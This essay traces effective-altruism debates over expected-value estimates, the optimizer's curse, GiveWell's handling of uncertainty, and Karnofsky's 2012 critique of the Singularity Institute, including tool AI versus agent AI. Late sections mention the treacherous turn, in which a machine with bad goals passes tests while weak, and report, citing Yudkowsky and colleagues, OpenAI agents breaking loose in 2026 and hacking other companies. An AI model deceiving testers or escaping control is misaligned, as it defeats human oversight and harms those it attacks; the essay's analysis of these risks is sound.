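Yudkowsky thought the charts in the essay showed a different mistake. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 10 has an error of 1, he argued, the prior and the estimate can hardly both be right, and the sensible reaction is confusion rather than a compromise at 5. His objection is sound here, since on those assumptions an estimate that high should turn up less than once in a trillion tries. But it doesn't apply to the case that mattered most to Karnofsky, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10, which is quite unsurprising.

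Yudkowsky largely agreed with the main point. He said he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large impacts, partly because such arguments tend to shut down debate. He thought AI had a large probability of an enormous impact, so he did not think the essay applied to him.

Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, called the explicit expected-value approach a straw man and believed he used the same method as Karnofsky. Another commenter disagreed, citing the exchange about deworming and a 2009 talk by the Institute's Anna Salamon. Vassar also argued that a weak link in an argument does not justify ignoring the strong ones, and that a donor convinced that friendly AI mattered most, but unconvinced by the Institute, should investigate further or find another organization to fund.

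Beckstead agreed that expected-value estimates needed adjustment but gave the adjusted calculation a much larger role. He wrote that, for people competent to do it, the best available expected-value calculation should be by far the most important input into a large philanthropic decision. He did not trust intuition to correct the calculation, because people are insensitive to scale and dislike ambiguity even when the odds favour them. After the November post, he said he had learned from Karnofsky that an absurdly high estimate can be evidence against a charity, but he still doubted that this could make work on existential risk less cost-effective than global health. Karnofsky replied that many actions in history would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation and that few had worked out, so even a claim such as a 1% chance of saving the world needed a substantial discount.

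Amodei thought the debate was taking place at the wrong level. He compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopelessly impractical. He wrote that for most of the extreme technologies people worried about, it was unclear whether anyone could yet do anything useful, and that a detailed calculation would not help until that changed.

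Another objection on LessWrong was that people who publish estimates have usually applied their own priors already. A reader who shrinks the estimate again may be counting the same scepticism twice, and should adjust only as far as their prior differs from the estimator's.

### The optimizer's curse

Karnofsky's argument is closely related to an effect in decision analysis that James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three projects are all truly worth 0, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimate will, on average, expect a value of 0.85 and get 0. The average shortfall rises to about 1.5 with ten projects and 2.5 with a hundred.

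Although each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the option that ranks highest in a comparison is disproportionately likely to have been overestimated. This counters the defence that an unbiased guess is safe to use. It also counters MacAskill's earlier remark to GiveWell that a risk-neutral donor should not be troubled by uncertainty that is equal in both directions.

The effect is worst when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the unreliable ones are more likely to rank first by luck. *The best cause will disappoint you*, an introduction to the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares well-grounded and speculative projects that are equally good on average. The estimates for the speculative projects have errors four times as large. In this example, a donor who follows the estimates picks a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly.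 A donor who ignores the speculative projects saves nearly twice as many lives.

Like Karnofsky, Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards a prior, and shrinking the uncertain ones more. The weakness of this remedy is that someone has to decide how widely the true values vary. In the forum post's example, the speculative projects are no better on average than the others, but advocates of AI risk believed that theirs were.

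### From better estimates to many perspectives

The November post concluded from the model that when information is poor, a donor gains more from finding new evidence than from finding a charity with a higher estimate. If a donor has K independent estimates that all put a charity at X, each with an error of X, the errors partly cancel and the adjusted value is KX/(X² + K). Its maximum is half the square root of K, which is 0.5 for one estimate, 1 for four and 5 for a hundred.

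Karnofsky warned that multiple cost-effectiveness calculations are seldom independent, since they tend to share data and simplifications. He preferred to look for ways a charity's story could be false, and compared this to investigative journalism. He said the model fitted the way GiveWell already chose charities.

Ron Noble, a commenter, found it strange that raising an estimate should ever lower one's opinion of a charity. Karnofsky thought this was natural, because if he had calculated that malaria nets saved a life for a hundredth of a cent, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

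In June 2014 he defended the same preference without the formula in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a post on GiveWell's blog that described two ways of reaching a decision. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into a chain of questions, takes the best guess on each, and accepts whatever follows. Muehlhauser's numbered steps from machine superintelligence to funding research on friendly AI fit this description. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion, common sense and the record of similar plans, and weighs their conclusions against one another.

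Cluster thinking differs from sequence thinking mainly in limiting how much an uncertain argument can influence a decision. In cluster thinking, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good. Karnofsky thought this protected people from errors they had not thought of, because one wrong step can ruin an argument that depends on a series of steps. He also believed that people with good track records in prediction tended to combine many perspectives. He still valued sequence thinking for generating ideas and identifying exactly where people disagreed, but he preferred cluster thinking for final decisions.

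A limit on the weight of uncertain arguments does not depend on a bell curve, so Shulman's objection to thin tails does not apply to it. But outsiders can no longer check the working, because it is much harder to dispute how much weight someone has privately given to common sense than to dispute a number in Muehlhauser's chain or Amodei's formula. The limit also discounts true extreme claims as much as false ones.

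### How GiveWell uses expected value now

GiveWell relies on these calculations more than it did in 2012, when it gave them only limited weight. According to GiveWell's December 2023 *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, its best-guess estimate of cost-effectiveness is the most important factor in choosing between programs, though not the only one. The estimate combines the size of a problem with a program's cost and effect, and GiveWell expresses it as a multiple of the good done by giving people cash. In its illustration for malaria nets in Uganda, the best guess is 18 times cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27.

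GiveWell now applies its scepticism of 2011 to the inputs of its cost-effectiveness estimates. One trial found that treating children for worms raised their incomes as adults by about 10%. Nobody has replicated the result, and it looks too large beside the small effects on schooling, so GiveWell cuts it by 87%, to about 1.3%. It keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements and takes the results for seasonal malaria medicine almost at face value. GiveWell makes these adjustments by judgement, without specifying a prior distribution. Its staff find it easier to judge what effect on income is plausible than what overall cost-effectiveness is.

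Critics have asked GiveWell to treat uncertainty more formally. Noah Haber won one of two first prizes of $20,000 in GiveWell's contest for critiques of its work, with an entry arguing that the optimizer's curse still biased its choices. Haber proposed calculating a full range of estimates for each program and ranking programs by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* instead favours an explicit Bayesian adjustment of the final estimates and reports the results of one. GiveWell agreed to publish more ranges but declined to rank by the 20th percentile. It argued that its inputs already reflect its doubts, so a further penalty would push the result away from what it believes, much as the reader on LessWrong had argued in 2011. GiveWell admits that it cannot tell whether its own downward adjustments are the right size,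 because nobody observes the true effects.

GiveWell will now fund a program that probably does very little. Its *Raffles, Deworming, and Statistics* compares deworming to a raffle ticket that usually wins nothing but is worth more on average than it costs. GiveWell thinks deworming most likely has little or no effect on people's later incomes, but the treatment is so cheap that a small chance of a large effect often justifies a grant. Donors who want more certainty can give to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund, which supports only programs in which GiveWell has high confidence. Its All Grants Fund also supports programs with a higher expected value and a greater risk of achieving nothing.

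## The case for charities with proven results

Donors could distrust large estimates without using GiveWell's formula. Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, had been living in Oxford among people who thought existential risk should come first. In August 2013, in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, he explained why he would keep giving to GiveWell's top charities unless a donation elsewhere would teach him something. He agreed that the far future mattered most "by far" and that people could influence it, but he doubted that they could do so reliably.

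People gave to global poverty instead of AI risk for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Some doubted that AI research would help, and better evidence could have changed their minds. Others thought that people alive now had a stronger claim to their help than people who might live later, which no research result would change. Others did not trust themselves to reach the right answer through a long argument about the future, however convincing it seemed. Wildeford doubted the evidence and distrusted his own reasoning, but he did not put present people first.

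### The record of plausible ideas

Wildeford began with programs that sounded sensible and failed. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had written a quiz in which readers guessed from descriptions which of eight social programs had worked, and few people did well. One of the eight, the Even Start Family Literacy Program, encouraged parents and children to read together but had no effect on literacy. A LessWrong reader asked whether Todd had picked the programs at random or for their surprising results. The question was fair because a quiz made up of surprising results cannot show how often common sense fails.

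GiveWell's history is better evidence, since GiveWell was looking for successes. People often repeated that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure blindness for $50, a figure GiveWell found suspect. GiveWell made VillageReach its top recommendation at an estimated cost of under $1,000 per life saved, then kept revising the estimate until it was unsure whether the charity had achieved anything. Wildeford's third example was the faulty deworming estimate that MacAskill had relied on. He argued that if people make such mistakes about programs they can visit and measure, their guesses about preventing extinction are probably worse.

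VillageReach had itself been a "proven" charity, and donors who trusted GiveWell's recommendation may have achieved far less than they expected. Estimates in global health could still be wrong, but there was data that someone could recheck to find the mistake.

Wildeford also cited the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when they study things that don't change and get feedback on their judgements, and badly when they study changing human behaviour without feedback. Predictions about the far future fall into the second group. One commenter, who had found expert forecasts of when AI would arrive nearly worthless, replied that AI's properties were easier to reason about than its timing. The commenter gave the example of the iPhone, which forecasters had failed to predict, though the laws of economics still applied to it. This reply supports the claim that advanced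 AI would be dangerous more than it supports the claim that a donation in 2013 would make it safer.

Some supporters of speculative causes argued that those causes would still beat the alternatives even if their estimates were a thousand times too high. Wildeford answered with an example from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. The rating agency Moody's had added a 50% safety margin to its estimated default rate for top-rated securities, but defaults were about 200 times as common as the agencies had claimed. Silver showed that the estimated risk of some mortgage-backed securities could vary by a factor of 160,000, depending on whether one assumed borrowers would default independently or all together.

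An error of that size would hardly affect Bostrom's totals, but it would easily reverse the earlier comparison between AI research and malaria nets, which counted only people alive at the time.

### Whether anyone would notice failure

Kaufman argued that people succeed when they have good feedback loops and otherwise tend to go in random directions. He thought this was a problem for charity in general, because donors buy things for other people. A customer who gets a bad product can shop elsewhere, but a family that never receives its bed net cannot. In global health, researchers can partly make up for the missing feedback by checking whether families use the nets and whether fewer children die. Donors who try to prevent extinction have no such check, because if the catastrophe never comes, they will not know whether they helped to prevent it.

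One reader replied that Kaufman had combined two questions. The reader agreed that donors cannot observe the effects of work on existential risk and correct their course, at least not as they could in an ordinary experiment. But the reader considered it a separate and much harder question whether donors can have good reason for confidence without observing those effects.

In the LessWrong comments on *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, somebody asked how MIRI would look different if it were as useless as the failed programs in Todd's quiz. The commenter who answered in most detail suggested watching for diminishing returns from its research, faster progress by outsiders on the same problems, and independent reviewers who consistently rejected its assumptions, but added that many other signs of failure would "look like the end of human life." Another suggestion was to give MIRI $150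 million for basic research, about 300 times its annual rate of spending in early 2011, and wait 15 to 20 years.

A MIRI staff member later replied to Wildeford's essay, arguing that it used the wrong comparison. He said people are bad at producing social change on purpose but good at building mathematical foundations, as Claude Shannon did for information theory and Andrei Kolmogorov for probability. He added that mathematicians get quick feedback, since a proof either works or fails. He also argued that if any one team was unlikely to solve the problem, donors should fund more teams.

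This is a good answer to the charge that MIRI had no feedback at all. But a correct proof only shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, and the theorem may be irrelevant to the machines people eventually build. The staff member accepted that critics could reasonably question the theorem's relevance.

Wildeford replied that he regretted talking mainly about what was "unproven." He had meant to ask whether a cause had tight feedback loops and whether the people working on it proceeded by experiment. He thought MIRI met these criteria in some ways but not others. The criteria help answer another reader's counterexample, Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine. It was the first vaccine, so it was completely unproven, but Jenner could test it quickly. In 1796 he gave a boy cowpox, exposed him to smallpox about seven weeks later, and saw that he did not fall ill.

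### Distrusting a convincing argument

Wildeford also thought that people drawn to AI risk should be suspicious of their own enthusiasm. Saving the world sounds more impressive than handing out bed nets, and people tend to overestimate how much they control. They also overrate plans with many steps. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 35% chance.

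Several readers objected that the wider world was biased in the other direction, since it spent almost nothing on existential risk. Wildeford clarified that he meant the effective altruism and LessWrong communities, where he thought the cause had high status. He had also listed biases that lead people to neglect speculative causes, including ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds.

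One of Wildeford's own arguments may be an example of that bias. He described a lottery ticket that costs $2 and might win $100, where the buyer knows only that the chance of winning is somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He found this bet unappealing and thought speculative causes were the same kind of bet. But the ticket is worth $0.67 at the worst odds and $10 at the best, so someone who thinks those two cases equally likely should value it at $5.33 and buy it.

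The bet is bad only if there is reason to suspect that the true odds are near the bottom of the range. One reader noted that people have reason to suspect this of a real lottery, because whoever sets the rules wants to profit from the players. That reason does not apply to AI research, because nobody set its odds. Wildeford's examples of failed programs are a better reason to expect poor odds, so the lottery comparison adds little to them.

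Sinick doubted the wisdom of relying on one line of reasoning. In *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (2013), he wrote that people who look for a single strong argument end up with views that new evidence can easily overturn. He preferred to collect many independent weak arguments, and thought four to eight could be enough for confidence in a subtle judgement.

How strongly several arguments together support a claim depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and has six arguments in its favour, each of which doubles the odds. If the arguments are independent, they raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%. If all six rest on the same assumption, they may count as only one argument and raise the odds only to 2 to 1.

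This way of thinking favours a cause such as malaria nets over one that depends on a long chain of reasoning. But it does not rule out AI risk, because advocates can collect weak arguments for it too. Sinick also advised against dismissing an argument as false when it is probably wrong but has a real chance of being right.

Critics replied that people can easily invent weak arguments for a view they already hold, and that people surrounded by one side will mostly hear that side's arguments. Sinick agreed that the first was a problem but thought it was smaller than it looked. The second applied to LessWrong, where a reader in 2013 would have seen many more arguments for worrying about AI than against it.

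### Paying for evidence first

Doubt about a cause can be a reason to study it. Suppose a speculative cause has a 5% chance of being ten times as good as malaria nets and is otherwise worthless. Giving to it directly is worth half as much as giving to nets (0.05 × 10 = 0.5). But if a donor with $1 million can spend $100,000 to find out whether the cause works, and then give the remaining $900,000 to whichever option is better, the expected result is

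0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.305,

or about 30% more than giving everything to nets. So the cause can deserve money for research before it deserves large donations. The philosopher Amanda Askell later defended the general idea in *The Moral Value of Information* (2017), a talk in which she argued that having little evidence for a program can make it more worthwhile to investigate.

Wildeford accepted this argument in his first essay but thought good opportunities to buy information were rare. Many promising organizations did not measure their results or publish enough for donors to learn from them. Others already had the money they needed, and the typical donor could not easily tell which organizations would produce useful evidence. He also thought donors could learn from GiveWell's top charities by practising on easier problems before moving on to harder ones.

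Critics asked why Wildeford's doubts should lead him back to malaria nets. One wrote that if he cared most about the far future, the case for MIRI's effect on it was better developed than the case for the Against Malaria Foundation's. Another compared him to a shopper who buys the first television he sees because at least he can see it. Wildeford answered that the other televisions had randomly set prices, so nobody knew what they were buying. A third critic did not fund direct work on existential risk because they agreed that nobody yet knew which projects would do the most for the future. But they thought it made more sense to pay for research or prepare to give more effectively later than to buy something that everyone agreed had a small effect.

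After many hours of discussion, Wildeford no longer thought it important to give even part of his money to the Against Malaria Foundation. Others had persuaded him that it already attracted a lot of money, so he planned to save his donations until he could use them to learn which causes worked. In a second essay he had also tried to define a fixed standard of evidence that a cause must meet, but he gave up the idea. He now thought donors should continue to calculate expected value, provided they stayed sceptical and kept measuring.

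He had also underestimated the cost of gathering evidence. After 22 randomized trials of bed nets, he wrote, a 23rd would have to test something more specific to be worth the money. He had underestimated, too, how much can be learned from organizations' work as they do it, which was a reason to fund some speculative ones and see what happened. For MIRI, his first suggestion was more review by outside experts.

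The revised position gave donors a reason to wait and investigate rather than buy bed nets. Over the following years, Wildeford became more favourable to work on existential risk and went on to run the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Helping the future by helping the poor

Another reply to the charge that bed nets do little for the far future was that a child who survives malaria may grow up to teach, start a business or solve somebody else's problem. Karnofsky called such indirect results flow-through effects, and in *Flow-through effects* (2013) he wrote that they might conceivably outweigh the direct benefits of a donation. He pointed out that nearly every measure of quality of life had improved since the Industrial Revolution, and that rich countries did better than poor ones on health, education and civil rights. GiveWell therefore did not think donors necessarily had to choose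 between improving lives in the short term and in the long term.

GiveWell considered global catastrophic risks the most worrying objection to this view. Karnofsky allowed that humanity might have been safer if it had never developed modern technology, but he thought that now that it had, faster development was safer than slower. He argued that richer societies could limit climate change by adopting cleaner energy, and that more trade would lower the risk of nuclear war by giving countries less reason to fight. The argument is less convincing for AI, because faster progress may also bring dangerous machines sooner and leave less time to prepare.

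In the comments on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord objected that rich countries may be better off without wealth having caused all their advantages, and that extra money does less good as people get richer. He called attempts to speed up growth in poor countries the main failure in the history of aid, but said health programs had been very successful. He added that even if the indirect effects were good, they could be tiny compared with the direct ones.

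Karnofsky thought the evidence on whether aid promotes growth was inconclusive, since countries with more obstacles to growth tend to attract more aid. He agreed that the evidence for health programs was better, and guessed that better health would help economic growth about as much as higher incomes would help health. He conceded that he was far from having shown how large any of these effects were.

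He then tried to show how an easier problem could be a better choice than a more important one. Suppose a donor has a 10% chance of solving a problem that would save 1,000 lives, or a 0.1% chance of solving one that would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on the smaller problem saves an expected 100 lives and working on the larger one saves 1,000. Now suppose that each person saved has a 1% chance of working on whatever problem remains, with the same odds of success as the donor. Solving the smaller problem would then lead about ten people to work on the larger one, with a combined 1% chance of success.

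Karnofsky concluded that working on the smaller problem was about ten times better than working on the larger one. But he left out the 90% chance that the donor fails to solve the smaller problem. With that chance included, the indirect benefit is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. The total for the smaller problem is then 1,100 lives, against about 1,000 for the larger one, an advantage of about 10%.

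Beckstead objected to the example on other grounds, arguing that the real world has many more than two problems, so a million survivors would have plenty left to work on, and indirect benefits should usually be roughly proportional to direct ones. Karnofsky agreed that his model fitted only special cases, but said his intuition also rested on the possibility that the people a donor helps will be better placed than the donor to solve some problems.

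That possibility does not especially favour malaria nets. The children they save are extremely poor, and most will have little influence on the world's economy or technology. Karnofsky had acknowledged in his post that flow-through effects make it more valuable to help people who are well placed to help others.

This defence also conflicts with Wildeford's first essay. One of his three examples of an unreliable appeal to common sense was the idea that more education and economic growth would help people handle future challenges. A donor still has to choose a particular program, and nobody knows how much that program will change the far future. Researchers have tested whether nets prevent deaths, but they have no comparable evidence about how saving those lives affects the world a century later.

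Karnofsky discussed whether GiveWell should look for such evidence in an August 2013 call with Beckstead, Shulman, Paul Christiano and Robert Wiblin, which Kaufman transcribed as *Flow Through Effects Conversation*. One of the others suggested that GiveWell spend less time refining its estimate of how many children nets save, and more on how lower child mortality affects a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky called such questions very important but feared that the answers would be "basically guesswork." He doubted that a rough calculation about the distant future would ever persuade him to drop a promising cause. He preferred short investigations of about 20 hours each, in which GiveWell asked experts what could be done about a problem and who was already working on it.

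### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis gave a more general reason to doubt that one charity could be best for both the present and the future. He opened *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) with a man called Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis wrote that what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, so we may suspect that Oliver started with his love of opera and looked for reasons afterwards.

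This holds even when two purposes are closely related. Suppose that 100 charities vary along a bell curve in how much they help the present and how much they help the far future, and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The best charity for the present will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for the present, but on average only about 1.25 for the far future. That is still better than almost 90% of the charities, though the best charity for the far future will score about 2.5. If each standard deviation represents a factor of ten in the good done, the best charity for the far future will help it roughly eighteen times as much as the best charity for the present will.

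Lewis's argument is therefore a weak objection to Karnofsky's claim that helping the poor is probably good for the future. It applies much more strongly to a donor who cares most about the far future and concludes that the charity they already supported happens to be the best way to improve it.

Advocates of AI risk were open to the same suspicion. A reader of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* on LessWrong noted that Yudkowsky had created the site partly to persuade people to fund safe AI research, and that much of the reasoning on the site led to that conclusion whatever direction it took. The reader did not necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and another added that a conclusion could be suspicious without being wrong.

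A donor who gives priority to people alive now can accept Lewis's argument without changing where they give, because they do not need malaria nets to be best for the far future. Advocates of work on AI risk would then have to show that their cause is also best for the present generation, which would itself be a surprising convergence. Writing later on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *antimonyanthony's Shortform*, antimonyanthony thought it plausible that work on AI would prevent extinction, but had seen no compelling estimate that an extra dollar spent on it could compete with GiveWell's charities at helping people alive now.

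## Karnofsky's 2012 case against funding the Singularity Institute

In 2012 the Singularity Institute was the obvious recipient for a donor who wanted to fund work on AI risk. That May, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend it. He thought that its arguments were wrong and that acting on them would make a catastrophe more likely. The organization also seemed to him badly suited to its task.

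Karnofsky had been more hesitant a year earlier. When he interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, he agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and said his doubts about their work counted for little because he knew so little about AI research. After many more conversations with the Institute's supporters and critics, he no longer believed his objections were a layman's misunderstandings. He still did not claim to have a tight case, partly because he found the Institute's own arguments too vague to refute.

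Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered. By September, he and Yudkowsky had both published replies.

### Why a proof of safety might not be enough

The Institute expected the first machine far more intelligent than people to have a utility function, a formal statement of what it tries to maximize. It wanted a theory for making that function "Friendly". Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute built such a machine, wrote what it considered an airtight argument that the machine was Friendly, had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument, and switched the machine on. Even then, he put the chance of disaster at over 90%.

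He supported this estimate with a comparison to cryptography by Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove a system secure and then discover a mistake in the proof, or in the definition of security it relied on. Karnofsky added that the programmers might specify their values correctly without foreseeing that those values would be catastrophic, or that the machine might have a flawed model of the world that caused no trouble until the machine had already made large changes. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

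Muehlhauser agreed that building a Friendly AI would be extremely hard and suggested further difficulties, such as the possibility that the people able to build one might prefer an AI that made them rulers of the universe. But he thought not trying would be even worse, because the result would almost certainly be an unfriendly AI. If every other approach is sure to end in disaster, a plan with a 10% chance of success is the best available. The 90% figure therefore counts against the Institute only if there is a safer way to build the machine, and Muehlhauser pointed out that this objection depended on Karnofsky's next one.

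Yudkowsky disputed the figure itself. He argued that human values are complicated but finite, so the number of possible mistakes is limited, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable people would miss one. He also said the Institute had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He said that proving a machine would keep its goals while rewriting its own code only made success possible, and that most goals that could be proved stable would still lead the machine to kill everyone.

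Nobody has built such a machine, so the 90% remains a guess. Yudkowsky has since become very pessimistic himself. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* describes him telling a respectable and well-funded field of AI safety that the problem is harder than everyone else thinks and that its solutions will fail. Karnofsky considered the difficulty a reason to experiment first, but if Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, a machine with bad goals could pass every test while it was weak, a problem Karnofsky did not address.

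### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky called his alternative "tool AI." His example was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than he was at planning routes. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can change the settings, follow the route or ignore it. Google Maps is not designed to maximize anything in the world, so it has no goal that tricking the user would serve. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both calculate the best action and differ only in their second instruction, which has a tool present the result to the user and an agent carry out the action.

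| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate from existing data which action would maximize a chosen quantity | The same |
| Step 2 | Explain the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. He believed this was possible for nearly all modern software, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. People could then use a very capable tool to study how to build a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary. He complained that the Institute had hardly discussed the possibility. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which people often recommended to him, simply defined an AI as a system that acts to achieve goals.

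Karnofsky had developed the idea the year before in a phone call and a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's donors. In the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn objected that a tool could easily become an agent. Someone would only have to add a short "master" program that repeatedly asked the tool for the best action and carried it out. The program might keep asking what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected rival groups to face pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for human instructions.

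Karnofsky accepted that a tool this powerful would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought even a greedy owner would want to use its advice to gain power and be afraid to let it act freely. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the two, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

Yudkowsky replied that tool AI sounded much safer when described in English than it would if specified mathematically. A program cannot check every possible action, so it needs clever ways to search for good ones. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new algorithms. A tool that did better on such problems would need to do original research and write its own code.

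Explaining the answer is also difficult. The only justification for a chess program's move is a search through billions of positions, and a tool might propose a DNA sequence to cure cancer without any explanation that a person could check. Rewarding the tool for accurate predictions could make things worse. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that he will soon die of it whatever he does. The patient believes this and kills himself, which ends the disease without his spending any money.

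Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and trading programs buy and sell shares too quickly for anyone to approve each order. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a systems administrator described writing programs to answer questions and, once they did so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned to do this safely only after many errors, and the programs still caused surprises.

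Yudkowsky thought tools and agents would be so similar internally that both would need the specialists the Institute hoped to train. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed tools would solve the whole problem.

Karnofsky answered that programmers had often found ways to make complicated software understandable to its users. Yudkowsky doubted this would continue to work, and cited the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The winning algorithm blended 107 algorithms, so it would be hard to find out why it made a particular prediction.

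Yudkowsky's doubt has held up better. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with billions of numerical settings that no programmer wrote, and researchers in a field called interpretability are still trying to work out what happens inside them. Even a system that only answers questions does not give its user the transparent view of its reasoning that Karnofsky expected from a tool.

### Why companies built agents

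The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would lead people to replace tools with agents, because a person who has to approve every decision slows the process down. Suppose a program takes 10 minutes to plan a job and a person takes another 10 to review the plan. Removing the person halves the total time, from 20 minutes to 10. If the program becomes ten times as fast, removing the person cuts the total by about 91%, from 11 minutes to one.

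In chess contests that let human players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the human partners' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, run experiments and use other software can learn more than one that only processes what people give it. An agent can also do everything a tool does, by reporting its answer and taking no other action. A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a tool looking for the best plan may recommend that its owner let it act, since the best plan uses all the resources available and the tool is one of the most useful resources its owner has.

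Tools did become agents. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a language model that predicted how text would continue, so it was close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Gwern was struck by how well it could still imitate an agent. Within weeks, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work on its own.

Companies now also train language models to act, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe 2025 as the year AI agents took off. They write that agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code could do programming tasks that took hours. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, explains that companies build agents because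 their users want them. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's critique.

Karnofsky wrongly expected that developers would normally avoid giving a powerful machine the ability to act until they were very sure of it, because giving it that ability sooner would go against conventional wisdom about safety. For commercial reasons, developers gave AI systems more freedom to act while the systems were still far from reliable.

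Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer has held up better. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. A program that could only display text to a user could not have done this by itself. But tool AI offers little protection if developers choose to build agents too.

The distinction still exists, since companies begin by training their models to predict a fixed collection of text. One critic of Gwern argued that this stage produces most of a system's intelligence, and that the ability to act is added to it. If that is right, Karnofsky's two steps are at least partly separable, and companies add the second because it is useful.

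### Whether the theory would matter

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions. In his view, the Institute's work would matter only if advanced AI arrived in a sudden jump, before less general programs had changed the world beyond recognition or given researchers much better ways to study the problem. A program superhuman only at philosophy, for example, might quickly make everything the Institute had written obsolete. He told Tallinn that the work was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

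Karnofsky also thought programmers might be unable to make a machine intelligent without making it helpful. The only way he knew to judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was by how well it helped people. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

Amodei had raised a similar doubt when he joined the phone call with Tallinn. When Tallinn compared work on AI risk to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied, according to Karnofsky and Tallinn's transcript, that there might be no bomb, that it might look very different from what they imagined, or that their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

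Tallinn answered that Karnofsky's own scenario also required several things to go right. The first advanced AI would have to be a tool, it would have to calculate its answers without harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous machine. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance because it had so many parts. Karnofsky said this scenario was close to his view but not exactly it, since he thought it most likely that narrower programs would make the Institute's work obsolete first. Tallinn also gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, which Karnofsky did not find unreasonable.

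Muehlhauser replied that the case for working on AI risk required far fewer assumptions than Karnofsky thought. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds and should start early because the problems might take a long time to solve. None of this required a machine to improve itself overnight. Even without self-improvement, change could be sudden if computers were already plentiful when somebody wrote the right program, because people could turn one AI into 10 billion as fast as they could copy the software. He added that the Institute was not committed to a single theory and wanted to train experts who could recognize when a line of research had become irrelevant.

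This reply made the Institute harder to evaluate. Karnofsky answered that donors can check whether a group with a narrow mission is delivering what it promised, but have to trust the people at a group that offers general expertise on AI risk. He therefore wanted stronger evidence that the Institute's people were exceptional.

According to Karnofsky's 2011 interview notes, one of the Institute's main research questions was how to build a program that could repeatedly change its own source code without changing its overall goal. Open Philanthropy's October 2013 notes mention workshops and Paul Christiano's work on "probabilistic metamathematics", an attempt to let a formal system assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about itself.

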